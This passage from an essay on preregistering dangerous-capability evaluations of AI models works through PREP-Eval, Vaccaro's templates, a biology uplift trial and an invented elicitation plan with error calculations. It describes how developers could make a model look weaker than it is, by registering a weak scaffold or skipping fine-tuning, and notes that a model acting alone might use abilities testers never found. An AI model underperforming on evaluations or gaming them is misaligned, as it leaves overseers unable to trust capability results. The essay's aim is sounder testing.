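| 4. Data collection | Run pilots, then the full test, and prepare the data |
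| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, run the planned analysis and check its assumptions |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions and, at step 6.4, file a final report that explains any deviations from the plan |

Evaluators can make the deposit at step 3.2 public or show it only to selected readers, such as a review board or a trusted third party, and they can remove sensitive details first. According to Carro and colleagues, a public deposit discourages teams from registering a study they have already run. Readers may ask for changes to the plan, and a team that has finished its tests can't easily make them. A private deposit would have the same effect only if its readers could also insist on changes.

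Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six cases. One is a safety evaluation in which red-teamers look for prompts that often make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produce false statements. For red teaming in general, the protocol's goal is to estimate risk from how likely and how harmful the faults are, rather than to collect as many faults as possible. In phase 2, the team decides whether people, software or both will write the hostile prompts, and considers how to recruit attackers and detect failures. It then preregisters these choices, tests them in a pilot and runs the full exercise.

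For five of the cases, including GPT-3, Carro and colleagues worked backwards from existing studies. The sixth, a comparison of two face recognition systems, is hypothetical. None of the six shows a team registering a plan, getting a surprising result and deciding what to do next.

### Planned changes and explained changes

Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", and evaluators may return to any earlier stage. If they can't find a suitable benchmark in phase 2, they can rethink the goals they set in phase 1, which is harmless because nobody has seen any data. After the pilots in phase 4, they can adjust the protocol and record the changes. In phase 5, they look for unexpected patterns in the full data and adjust the analysis plan, which is much riskier because they already know the results. They would disclose the change in the final report, but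 that would not remove the added risk of a false conclusion.

Two of the protocol's checklists come closer to an adaptation rule. In one, the team records which constraints are fixed and which it could relax. In the other, the team writes a contingency plan for each risk, and Carro and colleagues include inconclusive early findings among the typical risks. For that risk, a tester could commit to trying a second scaffold and a new set of tasks if the confidence interval included the capability threshold. But the protocol does not require the tester to set a numerical trigger, name the change or make only the changes listed.

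PREP-Eval requires evaluators to explain changes afterwards but only encourages them to plan for changes beforehand. A developer could register three elicitation steps, stop after a low score at the first, explain that more work seemed unlikely to matter, and still comply with the protocol. Readers would at least learn that two steps were skipped, which is more than they learn from most system cards. ICH would not call a trial with such an unplanned stop adaptive, and its documentation list includes the rule for making changes.

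Carro and colleagues also leave out how to turn a result into a deployment decision. They consider the protocol a poor fit for very short timelines and purely exploratory work, and doubt that it can cover everything a large laboratory does for a frontier model. Yet they think it is most valuable when results serve as evidence in high-stakes decisions. A dangerous-capability test shortly before a launch has a very short timeline and also informs a high-stakes decision.

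A common objection is that preregistration takes too much work at the start. Carro and colleagues reply that planning early prevents expensive surprises, such as finding out after the runs that there are too few tasks for the intended analysis. They also report that AISI said in 2024 that it used preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality, but they note that AISI gave few details about how to do this.

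### What to fix when another try costs a dollar

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues for preregistering behavioural experiments in which AI models replace human participants, a field close to AI evaluation. Psychologists learned the value of preregistration from failed replications. In one large project that Vaccaro cites, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

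Vaccaro thinks experimenters' choices can skew results even more easily in experiments on AI models than in psychology. Psychologists also have many choices to make, but they have to recruit and pay people for each new attempt. Someone running a standard benchmark can repeat it cheaply, but the tasks and scoring are fixed. Experimenters who work with AI agents can vary the design and repeat the experiment cheaply. Vaccaro lists 31 choices that could influence a result, including the model version, tools, prompt wording and treatment of refusals. Capability testers usually have fixed tasks, but they make most of the other choices on the list.

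To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether AI models are prone to anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen just beforehand. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could have picked versions that showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse.

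The experiment shows that selective reporting could support opposite conclusions, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of prompts alone, because the nine models may really differ in how prone they are to anchoring, and the five questions in how strongly they produce it. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether AI models are prone to anchoring.

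Vaccaro would have researchers register these details before collecting data:

- The exact model version, the date of access and settings such as the randomness of the output.
- The limits on tokens, time and retries.
- Every prompt, word for word.
- The main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it.
- The treatment of refusals and unusable answers.
- The version and instructions of any AI model that grades the answers.

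Because any single version could seem arbitrary when thousands are possible, Vaccaro says researchers can register a set of versions and a rule for combining the results, such as reporting the worst case. This suits dangerous-capability tests because if a model fails with nine scaffolds and succeeds with a tenth, an attacker will use the tenth. Testers should therefore run every registered scaffold and compare the best one's score on fresh tasks with the threshold.

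Unlike PREP-Eval, Vaccaro's template has a specific option for staged studies. Researchers may follow a rule registered beforehand, such as adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, or switching to harder questions if it is above 90%. This is a true adaptation rule, and it responds to a low score by giving the model more help, as a capability test should. However, the example does not specify what happens if accuracy is still below 20% after the change. Vaccaro does not ask researchers to calculate how often the rule would lead to a wrong conclusion, and accepts other departures from the plan if researchers disclose and justify them.

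Horton and two colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro answers that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are quick and cheap, because researchers can try many versions and report one. Vaccaro also argues that publishing the code is not enough, because anyone who reruns it reproduces only the version that the researchers chose to publish.

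### Registering after the piloting is done

The most serious objection to preregistration is that researchers can explore in private and then register whichever version gave the answer they wanted. Vaccaro would have them disclose how many prompts and models they tried and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis, and declare that data collection had not begun. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but thinks a written record makes lying riskier.

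Fresh tasks would not solve this problem in a capability test. Suppose a developer privately tries four scaffolds with true success rates of 10%, 15%, 25% and 30%, then registers the weakest. The registered test will correctly measure a rate of about 10%, and the model will appear to fall below a 20% threshold. Only the pilot history would reveal the better scaffolds. An embedded assessor with access to the developer's logs could check that history, which makes disclosure more useful than if it had to be taken on trust.

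A stronger safeguard is to register the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a pilot on 14 existing models, each in 11 configurations. The researchers then registered their plan on 25 March 2026. It covered future mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and excluded small and special-purpose versions. Six models later qualified. The researchers used Grok 4.20 for the confirmatory test and the other five to see whether the result persisted.

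An AI developer could similarly deposit its elicitation plan before a model finishes training. This would prevent anyone from choosing a scaffold because it made that model look weak. But the plan would rely on methods that worked for older models. CORE-Agent's instructions may have held Opus 4.5 back for this reason, so an early plan would need a rule for adding or replacing scaffolds.

Other recent studies have varied in how strictly they handled changes to models or equipment. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how AI models imitate political views, named six models in its plan and allowed additions if relevant ones were released during the study. It eventually used nine models with downloadable weights and three closed ones. The plan disclosed this option in advance but left the researchers free to decide which models to add. *Gubernaut* (2026), which tested software for regulating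 simulated emotions in AI agents, froze its results before adding a fourth model family under a separate registered plan, so the extension could add results but not alter the earlier ones.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of a scaffold around a language model, has the strictest rule. Its plan allowed one change of graphics card and driver before the first replication run, and any later change would stop the work. The researchers made the permitted change. These studies are small and have little at stake, but they show that evaluators can write workable rules for changes in a few sentences.

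### A preregistered trial in a biology laboratory

Human-uplift trials resemble drug trials more than most AI tests do, because their subjects are people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The main outcome was completing three tasks that model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

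Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. Hong and colleagues had expected 40.4% and 18.8% when planning the trial, so it was much too small. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could still have more than doubled people's chances. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the trial would have needed roughly 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

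Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began, and a detailed analysis plan after the start but before group assignments were revealed. They report several changes.

| Change | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Added an easier pass mark for pipetting, so that people could move on | Day 2 | Few people passed at first |
| Cut the required DNA yield from 5 micrograms to 1 | Before the first sample | Capacity of the laboratory kit |
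| Cut the required amount of virus by 80% | After the trial, before unblinding | Staff could give participants only small volumes of starting DNA |
| Replaced a z-test with Fisher's exact test | Before unblinding | Too few successes for a z-test |

ICH would class these as unplanned changes, but blinding made them much less worrying. The investigators could see that success was rare, but they didn't know which group had produced which samples, so they could not choose a pass mark or a test to favour one group. CARISA's investigators could not favour a group either when they enlarged their trial.

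The change of test still affected one secondary result, though not the main outcome, where neither test would have shown a benefit (p-values of about 0.64 for the z-test and 0.76 for Fisher's). In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.059, but a z-test without a continuity correction gives about 0.042, just below the usual 0.05 cutoff. Success in cell culture was common, so the reason for the switch did not apply to that task. The investigators could not have known that the choice would matter, and with four such secondary comparisons, 0.042 would be weak evidence anyway. But the originally registered test would have given a different impression to readers who look only for significant results.

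The registered hypothesis was also poorly suited to showing that the AI was safe. The null hypothesis was that AI did not improve performance, so a trial that was too small would probably miss a real improvement and make the AI seem safe. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers planning uplift studies instead choose the smallest increase that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold one, and recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. Researchers would claim safety only if the results ruled out an increase of that size.

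Hong and colleagues' trial looks better by that standard, because its upper limit of 2.62 is well below five. But a fivefold increase from 6.6% would mean that one novice in three succeeded, and anyone who considers a doubling dangerous would still find the trial inconclusive. The investigators would have to choose the threshold before seeing the results, since afterwards they could easily find one that the data satisfy.

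### What the trial fixed about the models

Hong and colleagues defined the permitted models by company instead of by version. Participants could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the investigators blocked all others. GPT-5 therefore became available for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. These additions followed the companies' releases and did not depend on the trial's results, so they created no obvious bias. But the trial measured the effect of a changing mixture of models, so it can't show how much GPT-5 would have helped from the start.

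The investigators' elicitation plan was less ambitious. Everyone received four hours of general training in using AI models before random assignment, and the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. People in the AI group then used the models as they liked. Some barely used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although images could have helped with tasks such as judging the health of cells. Heavier users did not do clearly better in cell culture, but the estimate was very imprecise.

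An adaptation rule could have prescribed extra training if few people were using images by the second week. The trial would then have come closer to testing what a well-prepared novice could do, though this would also have changed the estimand. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because participants may not have elicited the models' full abilities.

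By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, all three companies had released newer models. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial it ran, calls the study a "snapshot of mid-2025 AI capabilities". In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) presented a reanalysis of participants' conversations with the models. It found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, while 2026 models were more accurate. Better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work, but a developer could not safely use the 2025 result to argue that a 2026 model gives novices no help.

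### Secret tasks and outdated plans

A public plan for a dangerous-capability study might reveal hazardous methods, so Vaccaro, Song and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a secure registry. Only approved auditors could read the plans, and independent experts would review the methods before data collection. *What Does a Harness Repair?* offers a simpler partial solution. It registered its plan under an embargo and published a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer could publish such a code at the start and show auditors the plan later. That would prove the plan had not changed, but reviewers could not criticise a weak plan before the tests, so the registry with expert review seems better.

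The other objection is that plans and results go out of date too quickly, because human trials take months and new models appear within weeks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues propose using earlier trials to learn how uplift changes with benchmark scores, then forecasting uplift for each new model. Researchers would run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose forecast uplift exceeded a preset limit.

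This rule would be useful for ordering more tests, but it is too early to rely on it for cancelling them. Few large trials are available for estimating how benchmark scores relate to trial results, and in Hong and colleagues' trial, models that beat experts on biology benchmarks gave novices little measurable help. Weak elicitation, such as a poor scaffold, could also lower the benchmark scores and therefore the forecast, so nobody would run the human trial that might have exposed the mistake.

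## A prespecified elicitation plan worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model can't yet solve most of a set of cyber tasks, and wants outsiders to believe the result. It writes an elicitation plan and deposits it before testing starts. No published plan seems to combine everything this one would need. The closest proposal is Vaccaro's option for staged studies. It borrows from registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data. But Vaccaro meant it for behavioural experiments, which have no capability threshold. METR's procedure for sorting failures supplies part of what is missing. The fictional plan described here draws on both, and all its numbers are invented.

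### The plan and its first result

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | 50% of tasks solved |
| Line for the decision | 40%, which leaves a 10-point margin for elicitation that nobody has tried |
| Estimand | The frozen version's success rate, with one attempt per task and 10 million tokens per attempt |
| Tasks | 100 development tasks and 200 held-out tasks, chosen at random from one pool |
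| Elicitation steps | A baseline scaffold, a better scaffold and fine-tuning, all compulsory |
| Adaptation rule | Freeze the version with the highest development score and run it once on every held-out task |
| Verdict | "Below threshold" only if the one-sided 95% upper bound is under 40% |

On the development tasks, the baseline solves 18 of 100, the better scaffold 27 and the fine-tuned version 34. The testers freeze the fine-tuned version, so nobody may change its weights, prompts, tools or limits. A colleague outside the team then runs it on the held-out tasks, and it solves 62 of 200, or 31%. The testers base the verdict on this result rather than the 34%, because chance tends to inflate the best of several scores.

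The upper bound allows for bad luck in the choice of tasks. With p as the observed success rate and n as the number of tasks, the usual approximation is

upper bound = p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 62 of 200 tasks, the upper bound is 0.31 + 1.645 × 0.0327, or about 36%. This is under 40%, so the testers report "below threshold". If the model had solved 70 tasks, the bound would have been about 40.5% and they could not have reported this, even though the observed rate of 35% is under 40%. The highest score that allows a "below threshold" report is 68. An exact calculation gives slightly higher bounds for 62 and 70 tasks, about 37% and 41%, but the same maximum score.

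The verdict depends on the 10-point margin as much as on the test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and justify them to outside experts. The margin is one such assumption, because it implies that untried methods would add no more than 10 points. With a margin of 28 points, the largest gain in Starace's comparison, the line would be 22% and this model could not pass.

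Drug companies rarely face this problem, because patients take roughly the dose the trial tested. An attacker, however, may run the model in a way the testers never considered.

### Presuming that the model is capable

The plan reverses the usual null hypothesis. The testers presume that the frozen version solves at least 40% of such tasks until the results show otherwise, so a type I error would falsely reassure them that it solves fewer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a general reason for this reversal: while most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, safety researchers have to show what nobody can make it do.

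The choice of null hypothesis matters most when a test is small. Suppose the testers have only 20 held-out tasks and the model's true success rate is 50%. If the null hypothesis were that the model is under the 40% line, they would need 13 successes to reject it at the 5% level. The model would solve that many only 13% of the time, and the other 87% of the time the developer could announce that it had found no significant evidence of danger. If the null hypothesis is instead that the model is at or above the line, the testers can clear the model only if it solves three tasks or fewer, which would happen about 0.1% of the time. Under this rule, a developer that uses too few tasks reduces its own chance of clearing the model.

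With 200 tasks and a pass mark of 68, the plan has these operating characteristics:

| True success rate of the frozen version | Chance of a "below threshold" report |
|---|---|
| 25% | More than 99% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 35% | 41% |
| 40% | 5% |
| 45% | 0.1% |

A model with a true solve rate of 35% will fail more often than not. The plan could offer its developer a second batch of 200 held-out tasks, as long as it corrects for the extra look. A simple correction allows a 2.5% risk at each look. The model would then pass if it solved at most 66 of the first 200 tasks, or at most 140 of all 400. A model that solved 70 tasks in the first batch could still pass by solving no more than 70 in the second. The second batch raises a 35% model's chance of passing to roughly 55%. The testers must use the same frozen version of the model for both batches.

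The fictional threshold is high, which keeps the test small. For some attacks, success on one task in a hundred might be too much. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that testers would need 299 tasks without a single success to keep the risk of wrongly clearing a model that succeeds at that rate below 5%. Ruling out lower rates takes more tasks, and at some point the test becomes too large to run. For such cases, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

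### When every version has to pass

The verdict so far covers only the frozen version. To claim that all three versions are below 40%, the developer would have to run all three on held-out tasks, and each would have to pass at the 5% level. This is an intersection–union test, whose null hypothesis is that at least one version is at or above 40%. As in the betting test, where every setting had its own stake, running three tests requires no correction, because a version at or above 40% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

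INHANCE was the opposite case, because Novartis could have claimed success if any one of several doses had worked. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger explains that in this type of problem, called a union–intersection test, each separate test has to be stricter than 5% to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. Capability testers would need the same correction if they could clear a model whenever any version passed. But one passing version shouldn't be enough to clear a model, because an attacker will use the strongest version.

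Vaccaro and colleagues reach a related conclusion about uplift trials. They recommend lenient corrections for multiple tests, because strict ones can hide a real danger, and publishing both the corrected and uncorrected results. They mainly consider studies whose null hypothesis is that AI gives no extra help. Reversing the null hypothesis and requiring every version to pass removes the need for a correction.

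Picking the highest scorer also errs on the side of caution here, whereas in a drug trial it makes a useless drug look effective. Suppose the three versions were equally good, each with a true rate of 31%, and the testers ran all of them on 200 held-out tasks. The highest of the three scores would average about 34%, so a developer that used it for its verdict would slightly overestimate its model's capability.

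Choosing by development score is a little less safe, because a weaker version can score higher by luck. If the better scaffold's true rate is 27%, the fine-tuned version's is 34%, and each version attempts its own 100 tasks, the scaffold will score higher about 14% of the time. ICH asks sponsors to calculate the equivalent figure for a trial, the probability that an adaptive design selects the better dose.

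Such a mix-up can lead to false reassurance. Suppose the fine-tuned version's true rate is 42% and the scaffold's is 32%. Testers who freeze whichever looks better will clear the model about 6.5% of the time, usually because they froze the scaffold by mistake. If both versions had to pass, testers would clear the model about 1% of the time. When the extra runs are feasible, the plan should require every version to pass.

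### How a trigger lets a dangerous model through

These precautions don't help if the testers never build the strongest version. The plan requires fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is expensive, and a developer might prefer to do it only when a model looks promising. A rule that required fine-tuning only if the baseline solved at least 20 of the 100 development tasks would be precise and easy to audit, but it would have ruled out fine-tuning in the fictional example, where the baseline solved 18.

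Now take a model with a true baseline rate of 15% that fine-tuning would lift to 55%, which is over the threshold. The chance that it solves at least 20 of 100 tasks is about 11%, so about 89% of the time the testers don't fine-tune it and freeze the better scaffold instead. If the true rate with that scaffold is 25%, the model passes the held-out test more than 99% of the time. The developer therefore clears a dangerous model about 89% of the time while following a plan with a stated error rate of 5%. That 5% covers only the error in measuring the frozen version, not the chance that the testers froze the wrong version because they never made the fine-tuned one.

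Running more baseline tasks would make this worse. With 400 tasks and a cutoff of 80, the model would qualify for fine-tuning less than 1% of the time. The larger test measures the baseline more accurately, but a low baseline is a poor predictor of how much a model will gain from further elicitation.

Kaur's analysis shows why an outsider learns little from such a test. A clean result is informative only to the extent that the procedure would have found the danger if it was there. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that fine-tuning would lift the model to 55% or only to 25%. If the developer follows the plan with the trigger and reports "below threshold", the outsider should still put the chance of the 55% case at about 47%. If fine-tuning had been compulsory, the same report would have reduced that chance almost to zero.

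Developers do use triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a framework under which the developer conducts in-depth evaluations, with fine-tuning and other elicitation, if preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". This trigger is better than a cutoff of 20 in 100 because it requires more work when the developer is in doubt. But a preliminary test with little elicitation may not rule out anything.

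*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime then ran the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% with one attempt each and 100% with several. A model with a 5% baseline would almost never solve 20 tasks in 100, so the trigger would have ended the search.

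A safer rule would give low scorers more testing, and a published stopping rule already does this for repeated runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that normally stops running a model once its estimated success rate is precise enough. If the estimate is below 1%, the software by default treats the uncertainty as five times larger, so the runs continue and a rare success is more likely to appear. But these extra runs use the same set-up, so the 15% model would keep failing until somebody fine-tuned it.

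### Comparing the rules on error and cost

A trigger could instead depend on the type of failure, as it does in METR's guidelines. Suppose the testers read 40 randomly chosen failed runs from the baseline and fine-tune the model if at least five failed in a way that training could plausibly fix, such as a refusal, a badly formed command or giving up early. When fine-tuning raises a model's success rate from 15% to 55%, it turns about 40 of every 85 failures into successes, so a good reader should find many signs of fixable failures in the transcripts.

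The cost comparison uses 20 hypothetical models that all start at 15%. Fine-tuning would lift one of them to 55% and the other 19 to 25%. Fine-tuning costs $50,000 per model, and reading the transcripts costs $2,000. The readers recognise some share of the failures that training would fix, and they never flag any others.

| Rule | Chance of missing the 55% model | Chance of fine-tuning a 25% model | Average cost for 20 models |
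|---|---|---|---|
| Always fine-tune | Almost none | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| Fine-tune if the baseline solves 20 of 100 | 89% | 11% | About $110,000 |
| Failure type, if readers recognise half | 3% | 8% | About $170,000 |
| Failure type, if readers recognise one in five | 68% | 0.2% | About $60,000 |

The score trigger saves money mainly by leaving most models without fine-tuning. All 20 models have the same baseline, so each has the same 11% chance of being fine-tuned, whether or not it is dangerous. With good readers, the failure trigger catches nearly every dangerous model for about a sixth of the cost of always fine-tuning, but with poor readers it misses most of them. Nobody knows how many fixable failures real readers would recognise. A developer could find out by fine-tuning several older models regardless of what the readers predict, then comparing the results with their predictions.

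The error rates don't determine which rule to choose. *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials* (Lindley, 1998) discusses a similar problem, how to judge whether two versions of a drug are equivalent. It argues that this is a decision as well as an inference, so the analysis should include the losses from each mistake. Including them can give a seriously different answer from the usual significance tests.

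In the fictional example, always fine-tuning costs about $890,000 more than the score trigger and catches 0.89 more dangerous models on average, or about $1 million for each extra model caught. Compared with the failure trigger and good readers, it costs about $32 million for each extra model caught, because that combination misses so few dangerous models.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the loss is $100 billion, paying $32 million to catch a dangerous model is worthwhile when missing it carries more than about a 1 in 3,000 chance of such harm. A model over a threshold of this kind seems likely to carry more risk than that. The prices are invented, though, and a developer with many small models and a $5 million fine-tuning bill could reasonably reach a different answer. For a frontier model, it makes more sense to fine-tune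 every time and use the failure trigger to decide on further steps.

### Techniques that nobody listed

The developer can only list techniques it knows about. CyberSecEval 2 could not have included a scaffold that did not exist yet, and a 10-point margin would have been far too small for a gain of 66 points. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but can't put an upper limit on what it can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was the best possible.

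They make a partial exception for misuse by people, because testers then only have to find what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. Developers have some advantages over attackers, such as fine-tuning access and versions without refusals, provided nobody steals the weights. The exception doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found.

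The plan can partly address this by giving the verdict an expiry date. A "below threshold" verdict could lapse after six months, or as soon as a new technique raises any comparable model's score on the development tasks by more than the 10-point margin. The testers would then add the technique and repeat the test on fresh tasks. A capability result can go out of date while the model stays the same, whereas regulators don't normally withdraw a trial's result because someone has published a better way to give the drug.

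### Testers who learn as they go

Unlike the people who run a drug trial, capability testers have to learn from interim results to do their job. By the time they fine-tune the model, they have read hundreds of transcripts and know how it tends to behave. Part of the gain over the baseline therefore comes from the testers' experience, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. This is acceptable because the verdict depends only on how well the strongest version performs.

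But a team that has seen two weak scores may decide that the model is hopeless and fine-tune it half-heartedly, and an audit would find no step missing. To prevent this, the plan could set a minimum amount of work for each step, such as three training runs on at least 500 worked examples. The developer could also assign the fine-tuning to people who haven't seen the baseline score.

Learning after the freeze is harder to handle. Suppose an engineer finds a bug in the scaffold while the held-out test is running, and fixing it raises the development score from 34% to 45%. The report on the frozen version may still be correct, but the testers know of a better version. If they publish "below threshold" without mentioning the fix, they mislead the reader even though they followed the plan. The plan should require them to test any better version they find before the verdict.

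### Reused and overlapping tasks

Enrolling new patients gives a clinical trial new data, but testers can run the same task as often as they like, so the plan has to say which runs count. Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 40%, and the testers respond to each failed test by drawing another 200 tasks and trying again. With five tries, the chance that at least one test clears the model rises from 5% to about 22%. Every completed run must therefore count, and a retest is acceptable only if the plan included it from the start, with its own correction.

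Tasks can also overlap without being identical. Test designers often write one task and then vary its details, so 200 held-out tasks might be five variants each of 40 originals. If results within each group of five have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 tasks give only as much information as about 67 independent ones. The same score of 62 out of 200 would then have an upper bound of about 40.3%, and the testers could not clear the model. Kaur's calculations also assume that the trials are approximately independent.

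Variants of the same original task should also be kept together, either all in the development set or all in the held-out set. Otherwise the scaffold may have learned the answers to held-out tasks during development, which would make the held-out score too high. That error is on the cautious side, but it would make the model look more dangerous than it is and might tempt the developer to distrust the whole test.

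### When the launch date comes first

Fine-tuning might take two weeks when the launch is in ten days. Under a score trigger, the testers can't start it until they have the baseline result. If fine-tuning is compulsory, they can start preparing on the first day, though that won't always leave enough time.

If time runs out before every step is finished, the simplest rule is that the developer can't report the model as "below threshold." It can still launch the model, but it has to apply the safeguards for a model that is over the threshold. Anthropic already does something similar for its CB-1 threshold. This gives a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards a reason to start testing earlier. A drug company, by contrast, can't sell a drug at all until the trial is complete.

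If the developer keeps training the model after the freeze, the test no longer covers the product. The plan could allow small changes if the final model's development score stays within a few points of the frozen version's, but this check is weak because two identical models will often differ by six or seven points by chance on 100 tasks.

### Free exploration and a fixed confirmation

Testers could handle these surprises by leaving the search unplanned and preregistering only the final test. They could try any technique in any order on the development tasks, then freeze a version and run it on held-out tasks. Vaccaro's template permits this if researchers label the exploratory work and report it separately. ICH's looser rules for exploratory trials rest on the same idea.

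*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* tested a strict version, in which researchers explore on existing models and confirm on the next one released. The researchers looked for settings that made models support a false conclusion. In one task, the models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, when no capable model was publicly available. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, although neither day was lower on average. When a setting produced the false result on one model, the researchers tried it on the next. The false result disappeared in 73.9% of cases in the first task and 72.7% in the second. In the preregistered test, it disappeared for six of the seven settings that had produced it on the previous model.

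These results support fixed confirmation as a defence against forced findings, but they also suggest a problem for capability testing. If a prompt that works on one model often stops working on the next, the same may be true of a good scaffold. That failure exposed a false claim in the experiment, but in a dangerous-capability test it would make the new model look safe. Testers should therefore explore on the model they intend to clear, then confirm on new tasks with the same model.

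Even then, a fixed confirmation does not make up for a cursory search. A team that spent an afternoon on one scaffold could clear the model more easily than a team that spent a month on ten.

### Additions allowed, omissions not

The other remedy is to keep the list of steps but treat it as a required minimum. Testers may add any elicitation step before the verdict, but if they skip a listed step for any reason, they can't report "below threshold".

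As long as every version has to pass, testers in a capability test can add another even after seeing disappointing results, because the addition can't increase the risk of wrongly clearing the versions already on the list. The engineer's late bug fix can therefore be tested as another version. A drug company can't add an unplanned dose in this way, because the extra dose would give it another chance of a false success.

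The developer may change only the elicitation. The tasks, the scoring and the 40% line must stay fixed, because adding 100 unusually hard tasks, for example, would lower the score without showing anything about the model's strength. Any new version must be added to the existing ones rather than replace one, or a weak version that scored well by luck could displace a strong one.

The plan also gives developers a reason to try fewer versions, because every version must pass. A version with a true rate of 31% has an 84% chance of passing with 200 held-out tasks. Three such versions would all pass about 59% of the time, and ten would all pass only about 17% of the time, so a conscientious developer that tried ten would usually fail to clear a model that was under the threshold. These figures treat the results as independent. The penalty is smaller when all versions attempt the same tasks, because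 they then tend to pass or fail together. With 400 held-out tasks, ten versions would all pass about 84% of the time, the same as one version with 200. The plan could therefore set a larger number of held-out tasks in advance to allow for more versions.

The compulsory list can still be too short. A developer could name three undemanding steps, carry them out faithfully and do nothing more. Someone outside the company should review the list before testing begins, ideally with records of which steps helped with earlier models. Reviewers would need to repeat this for each new model, since last year's list may lack the most effective technique.

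A developer could use both remedies by exploring freely beyond the list and then confirming every version on held-out tasks. If it could adopt only one, the ban on omissions would be better. With free exploration alone, the testers could still skip fine-tuning the model that starts at 15% and publish a respectable held-out score. The ban would require them to fine-tune it, and a version that solves 55% of tasks has practically no chance of passing.
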